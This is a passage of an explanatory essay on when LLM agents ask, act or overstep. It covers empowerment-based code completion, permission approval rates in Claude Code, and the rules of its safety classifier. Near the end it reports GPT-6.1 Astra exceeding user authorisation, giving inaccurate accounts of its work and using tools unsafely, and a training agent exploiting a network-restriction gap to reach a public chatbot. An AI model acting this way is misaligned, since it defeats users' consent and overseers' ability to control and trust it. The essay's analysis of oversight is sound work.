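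*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instead rewards the question itself, according to how much it helps recover the missing information. The agent gets credit for a good question even if it later fails at the task for some other reason. But information gain doesn't account for how much harm a wrong guess would do, which was also the problem with the assistant that asked about the pens instead of the papers. This matters more for restrictions, which the agent can finish the task without knowing, than for details it needs to finish, such as the date when booking a flight.

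### Helping without working out what people want

An assistant may not need to ask if it can recognise which decisions to leave to the user. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. It writes the code that almost anyone would write next, without trying to infer the programmer's goal, and stops where she has a real choice to make.

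The method is based on empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens later. If a programmer's next words are easy to predict, writing them herself gives her little influence over the program, so she loses little by letting the assistant do it. To train the assistant, Ellis and colleagues took finished programs, picked a random point in each, and used a language model to estimate how predictable the following text was. The assistant learned to write the longest stretch for which

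probability of the whole stretch > 2^(−η)

where η controls how far ahead the assistant writes. With η = 0.32, the threshold is about 0.80. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.40, each given the words before it. The first three have a combined probability of 0.88, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.35. The assistant therefore learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

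In tests with a language model playing the programmer, one assistant trained this way more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the best alternative. In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent said they preferred the trained assistant to an untrained one whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the untrained one's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from the trained assistant.

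The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person compared with 333), and they were about half as long, so people may simply have liked being interrupted less. In the simulations, however, assistants with a fixed limit of 10 tokens solved fewer problems, so brevity doesn't explain all of the benefit. All the tests used competitive programming problems, where a bad suggestion wastes a little time but doesn't delete files.

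Ellis and colleagues expect the same approach to work for agents, which could automatically take actions that the user would predictably have taken herself. This is riskier than completing her code because a predictable action can still be harmful, as the way people respond to requests for permission shows.

### When people approve without reading

Coding agents can ask permission before each step, and Claude Code did so by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. If an agent relied only on that average and acted whenever approval was at least 80 per cent likely, it could skip every request.

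Most of the commands were probably harmless, but people also missed the dangerous ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it, and the share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Asking someone who nearly always says yes is hardly different from acting without asking, so a rule that makes an agent check constantly can undermine the oversight it is meant to provide.

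People responded differently to larger decisions, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. This may be partly because plans contain more to object to than single commands do. But the result also fits work by Garber and colleagues on the off-switch game, which found that a person can judge a proposal much better when she knows what it involves.

Anthropic now has a classifier, a separate program that checks each action before it happens, do most of the approving. The company's published rules for it cover the situations where checking matters most:

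- **Irreversible steps:** it is meant to block destructive actions and ones that nobody can undo.
- **Scope:** it is meant to block actions aimed outside the user's own systems, and it compares what the agent is doing with what the user asked for.
- **Secrets:** it is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants this has to leave the automatic mode or run the command herself.

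When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking permission for each step.

The classifier stopped 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the study. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that the other 11 per cent would still have got through. Anthropic itself recommends that people review important changes to live systems.

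The comparison may also exaggerate the advantage. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a careless click. In Anthropic's data from real use, 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in automatic mode. But users had chosen their own mode, a language model graded the sessions, and the company was evaluating its own product.

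Automatic checks greatly reduce interruptions. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a similar feature, reports that only about 7 per cent of chats in that mode interrupt the user at all.

Agents also stop to ask questions unprompted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, the study found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often, which suggests they had moved from checking every step to watching for problems. These counts are encouraging, but they don't show whether the agent asked about what mattered.

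### Knowing the limits and crossing them

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of its behaviour in internal tests. The model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used outside tools when this was unsafe.

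The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and getting it to push through obstacles. An agent may interpret a locked folder as either an obstacle or a limit, and rewarding it only for finishing encourages it to treat the folder as an obstacle.

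These press reports don't say how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped, or whether it knew it was overstepping. An agent that doesn't know what its user has authorised can find out by asking her. If it knows and goes ahead anyway, a clearer instruction or a better question won't help.

In the study by Huang and colleagues, agents kept to the restrictions in 98.7 per cent of runs when the instructions stated every one, but in only 46.6 per cent when the restrictions were ambiguous. Most violations in those tasks came from unclear instructions, and better communication could have prevented them. But the tasks had a time limit of five minutes, so the results are weaker evidence of how a model behaves when it works for hours and meets many obstacles.

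A developer could test whether a model takes unauthorised steps because it lacks information by asking it, before it acts, whether the user has authorised a particular step. If the model correctly answers no and then takes the step anyway, a lack of information didn't cause the failure.

Some of the cases Anthropic describes are hard to blame on an unclear request. In one, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mismatch. Claude may have been careless rather than wilful, but either way, asking the user another question would have added nothing, because the user had already specified how much access to give.

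OpenAI had a more serious case on 20 September, involving a model other than GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint reports that an agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, used a gap in its network restrictions to reach a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.
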